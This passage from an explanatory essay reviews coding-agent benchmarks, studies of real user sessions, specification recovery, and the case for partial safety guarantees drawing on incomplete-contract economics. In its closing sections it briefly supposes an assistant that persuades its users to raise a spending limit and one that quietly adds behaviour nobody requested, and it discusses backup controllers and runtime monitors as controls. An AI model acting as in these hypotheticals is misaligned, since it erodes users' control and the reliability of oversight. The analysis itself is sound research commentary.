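Correction helped overall, but most failing stages did not become fully correct. The model received a correction at 733 stages where the program failed a check after the model's first response. Only 113 of those stages (15.4%) became fully correct within two corrections.

That figure partly reflects how Feng, Wu and colleagues counted. They treated a stage as correct only if the program met all the requirements so far, so one lasting fault could make every later stage fail. The nine TypeScript tasks, most of which had five or six stages, accounted for 354 of the 733 failures, and models recovered from 14 of those failures, or 4%. On the other tasks they recovered from 99 of 379, or 26%. Each correction also described at most two problems, so a badly broken program might need more corrections than the rules allowed.

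Changes made in later stages sometimes broke requirements that the program had already met. Of 642 such requirements that the evaluator checked again at a later stage, 73 (11.4%) failed. None of GPT-6 Astra's 57 failed. Grok 4.6 recovered from the largest share of failed stages, but 13 of its 46 requirements failed when rechecked. In one task it repaired the first stage, introduced a crash during the second, and kept adding features to a program that no longer ran.

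In 198 of the 263 failed runs, the agent either skipped a relevant check of what the user would do or tested something else instead. One agent tested an internal routine for merging data. The test passed, but the part of the program that users reached still behaved in the old way.

### Requirements nobody had mentioned

A good developer can sometimes anticipate the next request. Feng, Wu and colleagues examined the 147 groups of requirements that came after a task's first request and checked whether earlier messages had hinted at them. Earlier requests had pointed in the same direction for 42 groups, but only 16 of those also had most of their exact behaviour settled and carried little risk if built early. Another 85 depended on information that wasn't available earlier.

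The models' results fit this division. Just before the evaluator requested one of the 16 predictable groups of requirements, the program already met it in 44 of 179 checks. For the 85 groups that depended on new information, it did so in 1 of 956. Once asked, the models implemented the new behaviour on the first attempt 77% of the time. For most later requirements, then, the models needed the information more than better judgement.

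A fact was "unavailable" if neither the conversation nor the situation so far had revealed it, so a real customer might have known it from the beginning. The figure of 85 out of 147 therefore does not measure how many requirements emerge only through use.

### Stopping at the first failure

*EVOCODE-BENCH* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 agents on 26 tasks with 5 to 15 rounds each. As in FeatureLoop, each agent kept working on its own program, and the tests covered both old and new requirements. But the first failure ended the run, and every later round counted as failed.

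| | FeatureLoop | EvoCode-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| After a failure | Up to two corrections, then the next stage | The run ends |
| Attempts at each task | One for each way of delegating | Four, with credit for a round if any attempt passes it |
| Later requirements | Only add to earlier ones | May also correct or contradict earlier ones |
| What the main score measures | Whether the finished program is right | How far an agent gets without a mistake |

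Shen and colleagues chose this rule so that a fault left over from round two could not cause a failure in round six. As a result, the score doesn't measure how well an agent recovers from mistakes, which is most of what a user's feedback is for. An agent that makes small mistakes and repairs them at once may suit a patient user well, but it would score badly.

Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, at 54%. When Shen and colleagues gave it a correct program from the previous round and asked for only the next step, it passed 77% of rounds. For most agents, the gap between the two scores was 22 to 40 percentage points, and they attribute much of it to the state of the agents' own code.

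The scoring rule explains some of the gap too. Suppose an agent has a 75% chance of passing any round, whatever it did before. It gets through five rounds in a row with probability 0.75⁵, or about 24%. The chance that at least one of four independent attempts does so is

1 − (1 − 0.75⁵)⁴ ≈ 66%

By round eight this chance has fallen to 34%, even though the agent's earlier code has done no harm. The difference between the two scores therefore does not isolate how much an agent's own code hinders its later work.

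### Users who follow a script

Both benchmarks fixed the final requirements and tests before measuring any agent. FeatureLoop starts from real requests, but its Excalidraw task combines five separate ones into a single story. EvoCode-Bench comes closer to simulating a user who changes their mind, because some rounds overturn earlier instructions, though engineers wrote these reversals in advance. Agents passed 43% of the early rounds that only extended the program, 32% of those that corrected earlier behaviour and 25% of those that conflicted with it.

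Nobody in either test looked at a working version and decided they wanted something else. The results show how well an agent follows a list of requirements that somebody reveals gradually. They cannot show whether building in stages gives people a better list than they would have written at the start, which is the main argument for working this way.

### What real users do

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest record of real behaviour, with almost 18,000 sessions from open-source programmers who agreed to share their conversations with coding agents. Users corrected the agent's work, rejected it or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts. Claude Code, the agent in most of the sessions, stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns. So users supply much of the missing information after the agent has built something.

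Few of these users seemed to change their goals. A language model sorted the sessions by the user's behaviour, and the most common type was the "expert nitpicker", who keeps a stable goal and corrects the details. "Mind changers", who change the goal partway through, accounted for 4.6% of sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the code and 8.0% of the others.

These figures probably understate how often requirements change. Each session got only one label, so someone who gradually became stricter about error messages could still count as a nitpicker with a stable goal. A session also ends long before most people have spent much time using the software. And Baumann and colleagues count a message like "no, sort these by date" as a correction whether the agent ignored an earlier instruction or the user has only just thought of the rule.

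Tang and colleagues analysed 11,579 sessions and found that developers usually refine their incomplete first requests as they go (cited in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, 2026). *RealSWE* (2026) found that people reporting a problem often leave out the behaviour they want, although this information is consistently useful to the agent. By contrast, removing reproduction steps, details of the user's system and other context from bug reports changed the success rate by only 1.8 percentage points on average.

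In *Sharp Tools*, Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025) watched 19 professional developers use an agent on 33 open issues in projects they knew. The developers resolved about half of the issues, and those who worked through an issue bit by bit succeeded more often than those who handed it over whole. They chose their own methods, so one group may have had easier issues. The model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, is also now old. *Agentic Much?* (2026) summarises what appears to be the same study and names the agent's lack of project-specific or tacit knowledge as the main barrier. Agents did better when developers supplied that knowledge.

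Feedback takes effort, and some people would rather not give it. In a survey reported in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 38% of developers said they work without an agent when guiding and correcting it would take more effort than doing the task themselves.

### Recovering a specification afterwards

By the end of a long session, the requirements are scattered among requests, complaints and code. *AfterVibe* (Paltenghi and Chandra, 2026) describes a way to collect them, in which a language model reads the conversation and the resulting code change, then writes a specification in English. The specification covers the purpose of the change, the essential design decisions and any facts a programmer could not work out from the existing code, and then gives a checklist of required behaviour.

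To test the specification, a second agent receives it along with the code as it stood before the session. The agent sees neither the conversation nor the finished program, and has to build the change again. Its score out of six is

3 × (share of tests passed) + 2 × (share of conditions met) + (1 if the whole matches the original, otherwise 0)

The tests come from commands in the original session. A language model extracts the conditions from the conversation, the code and the developer's summary, without access to the new specification.

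Paltenghi and Chandra tried this on 72 sessions from inside a company. Rebuilds from the recovered specifications averaged 5.06, compared with 4.23 for rebuilds from the summaries developers had written for reviewers. In one session, the developer changed a tool that deletes leftover records. The recovered specification required that a failure to read a record not count as a failure to delete it. The developer's summary left this out, and the agent that worked from it treated the two failures as the same.

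When a rebuild fell short, a model compared it with the original code and rewrote the specification. After up to three rounds, the average score rose to 5.74. This average uses the best score for each session, so it could not fall, and some of the rise may be luck. The tests, which make up half the score, were also weak. In 58% of cases, they passed on the code from before the change. The conditions were much more discriminating and never all passed on the old code.

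Rebuilding can also be used to look for ambiguity in a specification. *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (2026) recommends writing the specification first and giving it to two engineers or two language models. If their programs behave differently, the specification needs more detail. Paltenghi and Chandra's results suggest that it is unsafe to conclude the specification is detailed enough when the programs behave alike, because agents can fill a gap with the same wrong guess. In their study, an agent rebuilt each change three times, and pairs of failed rebuilds resembled each other almost as closely as pairs of successful ones (0.86 and 0.89 on a scale where identical code scores 1).

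A successful rebuild shows that the specification describes what the first agent built, but not that the developer wanted all of it. Paltenghi and Chandra treat the developer's requests, corrections and accepted results as a sufficient expression of the requirements, and do not report checking this with the developers. Suppose the first agent decided on its own to skip customers with no recent activity, and the developer never noticed. The recovered specification could list this as required behaviour, and a rebuild would get full marks for skipping them too.

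The conversation can help separate the two. If the developer asked for a rule, or complained when it was missing, that is good evidence that it was intended. If a rule appears only in the code, somebody still has to ask the developer whether it was deliberate.

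## Guaranteeing part of what is wanted

Even if questions and early versions cannot bring out everything people want, engineers may still be able to prove that a system meets the most important requirements. Defenders of guaranteed safe AI mainly reply to the difficulties of specification by arguing that a guarantee only has to exclude certain harms, and that people can judge the rest of the result in other ways.

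### The case for specifying only safety

Dalrymple and colleagues rank safety specifications from level 0, which is no specification, to level 7, which encodes everything people might want in every context. Their proposal does not depend on reaching level 7. Level 3 covers handwritten specifications for limited properties, which engineers already write for automatic controllers, for example to prevent robots from colliding. They also suggest computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens, and AI hardware that works only in permitted places.

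If nobody can say exactly where harm begins, engineers can write a conservative specification, which aims to reject every harmful result even if it also rejects some harmless ones. For example, a ban on synthesising anything that could enter a human cell would also block some useful gene therapies.

Defenders also separate safety from performance. A plan should reach a goal and avoid forbidden states on the way:

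Reaches(plan, goal) and for every time t: state(t) ∉ Forbidden

where ∉ means "is not in". The second half needs a proof. People can check the first half by proof, by testing or by looking at the result.

A backup controller can reduce what the verifier has to prove. Suppose a simple, trusted controller can bring a machine to a safe stop from most situations. A more advanced AI controller can then choose any action, as long as the backup could still take over after the AI's next few steps. If a step would make that impossible, the backup takes over immediately. The verifier never has to evaluate the advanced controller's strategy, but the method requires a safe state to return to.

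### Planning a trip to Rome

Suppose an AI assistant plans and books a holiday in Rome for a couple with 2,000 euros to spend. The assistant cannot use their bank card itself. It sends each booking to a small program, which pays only if

spent + price ≤ 2,000

The total starts at zero. If it is within the limit before a booking, this check keeps it within the limit afterwards. The total can therefore never exceed 2,000, however many bookings the assistant makes. The proof does not depend on how the assistant works or what it is trying to do.

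A second condition prevents overlapping flights. For any two different flights *i* and *j*,

end(i) ≤ start(j) or end(j) ≤ start(i)

An empty itinerary satisfies both conditions. So does one in which the couple land in Rome at 10:00 and take off from Oslo at 10:05. The couple can also require that each flight leave from the city they are in, and that the itinerary take them to Rome and home again, but they still have no condition for whether the trip is good.

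| Requirement | Status | Condition, or what is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Spend no more than 2,000 euros | Provable now | The running total of payments |
| No overlapping flights | Provable now | A comparison of scheduled times |
| Home by 14 June | Provable now | The scheduled arrival of the last flight |
| Enough time to change planes | Provable after a stipulation | At least 90 minutes between flights |
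| A central hotel | Provable after a stipulation | Within two kilometres of the Pantheon |
| A restful schedule | Provable after a stipulation | No departures before 9 a.m. |
| Activities that both of them enjoy | Left to judgment | They may find out only by going |
| A trip worth the money | Left to judgment | They may disagree even afterwards |

Each stipulation turns a standard into a rule, and like most rules it fits some cases badly. For example, ninety minutes is too long at a small airport and may be too short at a large one.

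Even the conditions that can now be proved depend on assumptions about the domain. The hotel may charge a local tax in cash that the program has no record of. A flight due at 11:00 may land at 12:45, after the 12:30 connection has left, although the scheduled times did not overlap.

The budget guarantee is still worth having. The couple can leave the assistant to work unattended, knowing that it cannot charge more than 2,000 euros to the card. But if they are travelling to a wedding, the guarantee does not ensure that they arrive in time.

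### Whether harm is easier to specify

A guarantee that covers only harm is still open-textured if the specification has to define "harm". Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, asks how anyone could encode harm for an AI system in an open world when medicine has not fully specified it after millennia. A surgeon who amputates a leg injures the patient to save their life. A doctor who withholds a risky drug may do harm by doing nothing. This is a particular problem for conservative specifications, because rejecting every doubtful action is safe only if inaction is safe.

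Young also gives a mathematical argument. Let O be the truth about whether something is harmful and S the specification. H(O) measures the uncertainty about O, and I(O;S) measures how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. Young's result is that for an ambiguous concept

I(O;S) < H(O)

so no specification captures all of it. But by definition

I(O;S) = H(O) − H(O|S)

where H(O|S) is the uncertainty that remains once somebody knows S. Young's inequality therefore holds exactly when some uncertainty remains, and that is the point in dispute. For the question "Is this list sorted?", none remains. The mathematics expresses the open texture of harm in numbers but does not prove that harm has it.

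The ratio I(O;S)/H(O), which Young proposes as a measure of how well a system is aligned, is a poor measure of a partial guarantee. Suppose half of all proposed actions are harmful. A specification that misjudges one action in ten at random, and so lets some harmful ones through, scores 0.53. A specification that blocks every harmful action and half of the harmless ones scores only 0.31.

Defenders can reply that a specification need not contain the word "harm". Dalrymple and colleagues suggest defining harm for a particular context, for example as a limit on how toxic a new molecule may be. Young similarly recommends hardware that limits a machine's speed, force and reach whatever its software does. These limits are a partial specification, so the two sides disagree more about what to call it than about what to build. The limits also leave gaps, since a limit on force can stop a care robot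 from crushing someone's hand but not from giving them the wrong pills.

### Assumptions in the world model

A verifier needs a world model to determine which actions would cause the listed harms, and critics of guaranteed safe AI doubt that anyone can build a good enough one for the most serious risks. Proving that a DNA sequence will harm nobody would require a model of human bodies, and proving that a message will mislead nobody would require a model of human minds. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because that also depends on facts about human cells. Critics add that the buyer of a verified machine needs some way to know that the physical machine matches the one in the proof.

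One reply is that a model can be right without being exact. The couple's assistant cannot predict how late a flight will be, but it can assume a delay of at most three hours and book only connections the couple would still make after such a delay. The proof then covers every delay in that range. Dalrymple and colleagues propose treating human behaviour the same way, with the verifier checking a whole set of things a person might do. A wider range rules out more plans, and an assistant that had to allow for any possible delay could never book a connecting flight.

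Another reply is to monitor the running system for signs that the model is wrong, and to switch to a backup if they appear. The guarantee was always conditional on the model, and monitoring tests that condition, so the critics' objection that a real guarantee would need no monitoring is weak. But a monitor can only detect errors in what it measures. For example, when the aeroplane slid along the wet runway, its wheel sensors correctly registered that the wheels were not turning.

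A shorter period of use also helps. In the earlier example of a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of error at each step, cutting the plan from 1,000 steps to 50 raises the lower bound from about 37% to about 95%. However, somebody then has to verify the system again every 50 steps.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that every method of making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes those assumptions explicit. This is a good reason to prefer a written model to an unwritten one, but a weaker reason to trust the guarantee, because the model states only the assumptions that somebody noticed. The guarantee can still fail if an unstated assumption is false, such as the assumption that visitors can't jump over the zoo's turnstile.

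### Losses in what the specification omits

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines what happens when a system pursues an objective that covers only some of the things people value. In its example, the designers of a website that recommends content care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, content diversity and community well-being. Each of the four has a score, and the total value to the designers is the sum of the scores. Attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the scores cannot add up to more than 100. Well-being is extremely hard to measure, and the designers tell the system to maximise only revenue and engagement.

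The table follows one possible path, assuming that no score can fall below zero.

| Stage | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | The system's objective | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 6.8 | 4 | 17.6 |
| Early improvement | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Further optimisation | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Maximum | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the designers gain, because revenue and engagement were low. After the midpoint their objective keeps rising while the total falls.

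Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if such a process settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the system could take a little more from that attribute and spend it on one in the objective. This need not be a disaster, since the lowest value may be tolerable. They also prove that the result can be worse than any level one cares to name, but only under certain conditions:

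- The attributes compete for limited resources.
- The objective never changes, always rewards more of each listed attribute, and the system pushes it as high as it can go.
- A large enough change to the world in any direction is either impossible or bad.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

One reply is that a safety specification is a limit to satisfy rather than a score to maximise. Dalrymple and colleagues require a specification that a system can satisfy completely, so that it gains nothing by going further. For example, the specification could set a budget of 2,000 euros but could not ask for the result to be "as cheap as possible".

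This reply is correct about the specification, but it leaves open how to choose among the plans that pass. If the assistant looks for the cheapest, it may book a hotel beside a motorway, just inside the two-kilometre limit, and leave exactly 90 minutes for every connection. It is less likely to violate requirements the specification omits if it stops at the first acceptable plan, or offers the couple several and lets them choose.

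Limits reduce the damage. If the website's designers require diversity and well-being to stay at 3 or above, the system ends with a total value of 18.8 instead of 14.1. If they set a limit only on well-being, the total is 16.5 and diversity still falls to zero. A partial specification protects what it lists, but the designers left well-being out of the objective because they could not easily measure it, and a verifier would have the same difficulty checking a limit on it.

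Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a broader limit, requiring the system to leave every unmentioned attribute unchanged. Any gain in the objective is then a real gain, but they acknowledge that making a system preserve a large and unknown set of things is hard.

### What contracts leave out

People have long made agreements that cannot cover every case. In his Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (2017), the economist Oliver Hart observes that real contracts are "poorly worded, ambiguous, and leave out important things". His work with Sanford Grossman and John Moore concerns who has the right to decide whatever a contract leaves out. Economists call this right residual control, and in their theory, owning an asset means holding that right over it.

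Suppose a power plant opens beside a coal mine and signs a long-term contract with it for pure coal. The contract cannot list every possible impurity. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the impurity that matters, and the contract allows the mine to supply coal with a lot of ash. The mine can demand a high price for cleaner coal because bringing coal from elsewhere would be expensive. If the power plant had bought the mine, it could order the cleaner coal. But then the mine's manager would have less reason to look for new ideas, because she would need permission to try them and might lose some of the reward.

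The same problem arises in private prisons where, as with the recommendation system, the losses are in what the document omits. Governments' contracts with prison companies cover food, hygiene, health care and education in some detail. According to a paper by Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, the contracts cover the use of force and the quality of the guards in much less detail, so a company can save money by hiring unqualified staff.

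Economists disagree about the foundations of this theory. Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole showed that fully rational parties could often make ownership unnecessary by writing a clever procedure into the contract. Hart knows of no real contract that uses one and concludes that people are not fully rational. The dispute is about why residual control matters so much, and it doesn't cast doubt on the observation that contracts have gaps.

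*Agreeing Now to Agree Later* (Hart and Moore, 2004) describes a contract that closely resembles a partial specification. The contract lists the outcomes that the parties may still consider later and rules out all others. A longer list keeps more options open but gives the parties less confidence to invest. The parties bargain over the outcomes on the list, whereas an AI assistant with a partial specification picks one of the permitted outcomes itself unless somebody arranges otherwise.

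*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies this literature to the objectives that developers give AI systems. The paper argues that errors in those objectives are routine and largely unavoidable, for many of the same reasons that contracts are incomplete. Designers do not think of everything, extra detail costs money, and some things are impossible to describe or measure.

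Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a robot with a person, each rewarded only for carrying boxes across a room. If a vase is in the way, the robot knocks it over. The person walks around it, because customs, courts and the prospect of shame or dismissal add implied terms to the contract. A fixed rule about vases could not replace these terms, because breaking the vase may be right if the boxes hold urgently needed medical equipment, unless the patients consider the vase sacred. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want AI systems to predict what a community would condemn. Language models can now often do this, but their predictions are still judgments and may differ from one model to another.

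Another of their lessons is that it can be better to reward the measurable part of a job weakly or not at all. A school that pays teachers by test scores, for example, may get less creative teaching. By the same reasoning, the couple may get a better holiday if they don't reward their assistant for saving money.

### Referral, authority and revision

A partial specification needs a way to send a person the cases it leaves open, because otherwise the AI system will decide them. The couple's payment program could hold every non-refundable booking above 200 euros until one of them approves it. A verifier can prove that the program always waits for approval, but not that 200 euros is the right threshold or that no cheaper booking will spoil the trip. The program also needs a safe default if nobody answers. It can let a holiday offer lapse, but a self-driving car at speed needs a backup system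 that can bring it to a stop.

Somebody also needs the authority to answer. The two travellers need to settle beforehand whose choice counts if they disagree about a hotel. If the company that runs the assistant controls how the assistant ranks hotels, the company can favour those that pay commission without violating any condition on the couple's list. Even the right to decide may not be enough. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use a distinction from the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole between formal authority, which is the right to decide, and real authority, which is the capacity to do so. A traveller who sees only one hotel and a button marked "approve" has only formal authority.

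Finally, people must be able to revise the specification. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that regularly changing an incomplete objective can guarantee improvement, up to a point, under three conditions. The system must not waste what it takes from omitted attributes, people must know which attributes currently matter most to them, and the system must change the world slowly compared with how quickly they respond. If the system may be wasteful, the best that people can guarantee is to switch it off at once and gain nothing. Engineers might be able to enforce the first and last conditions, because these concern the system, but the second requires people to notice what they are losing.

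The power to revise also weakens the original guarantee. Moore and Hart (1988), in *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation*, find that a contract can include a procedure for changing its terms, but the parties' freedom to negotiate a new contract severely limits what the procedure can achieve. Similarly, if the couple can raise their budget during the trip, a verifier can prove only that the assistant never exceeds the latest limit they set. That proof does not protect them from an assistant that persuades them to raise the limit.
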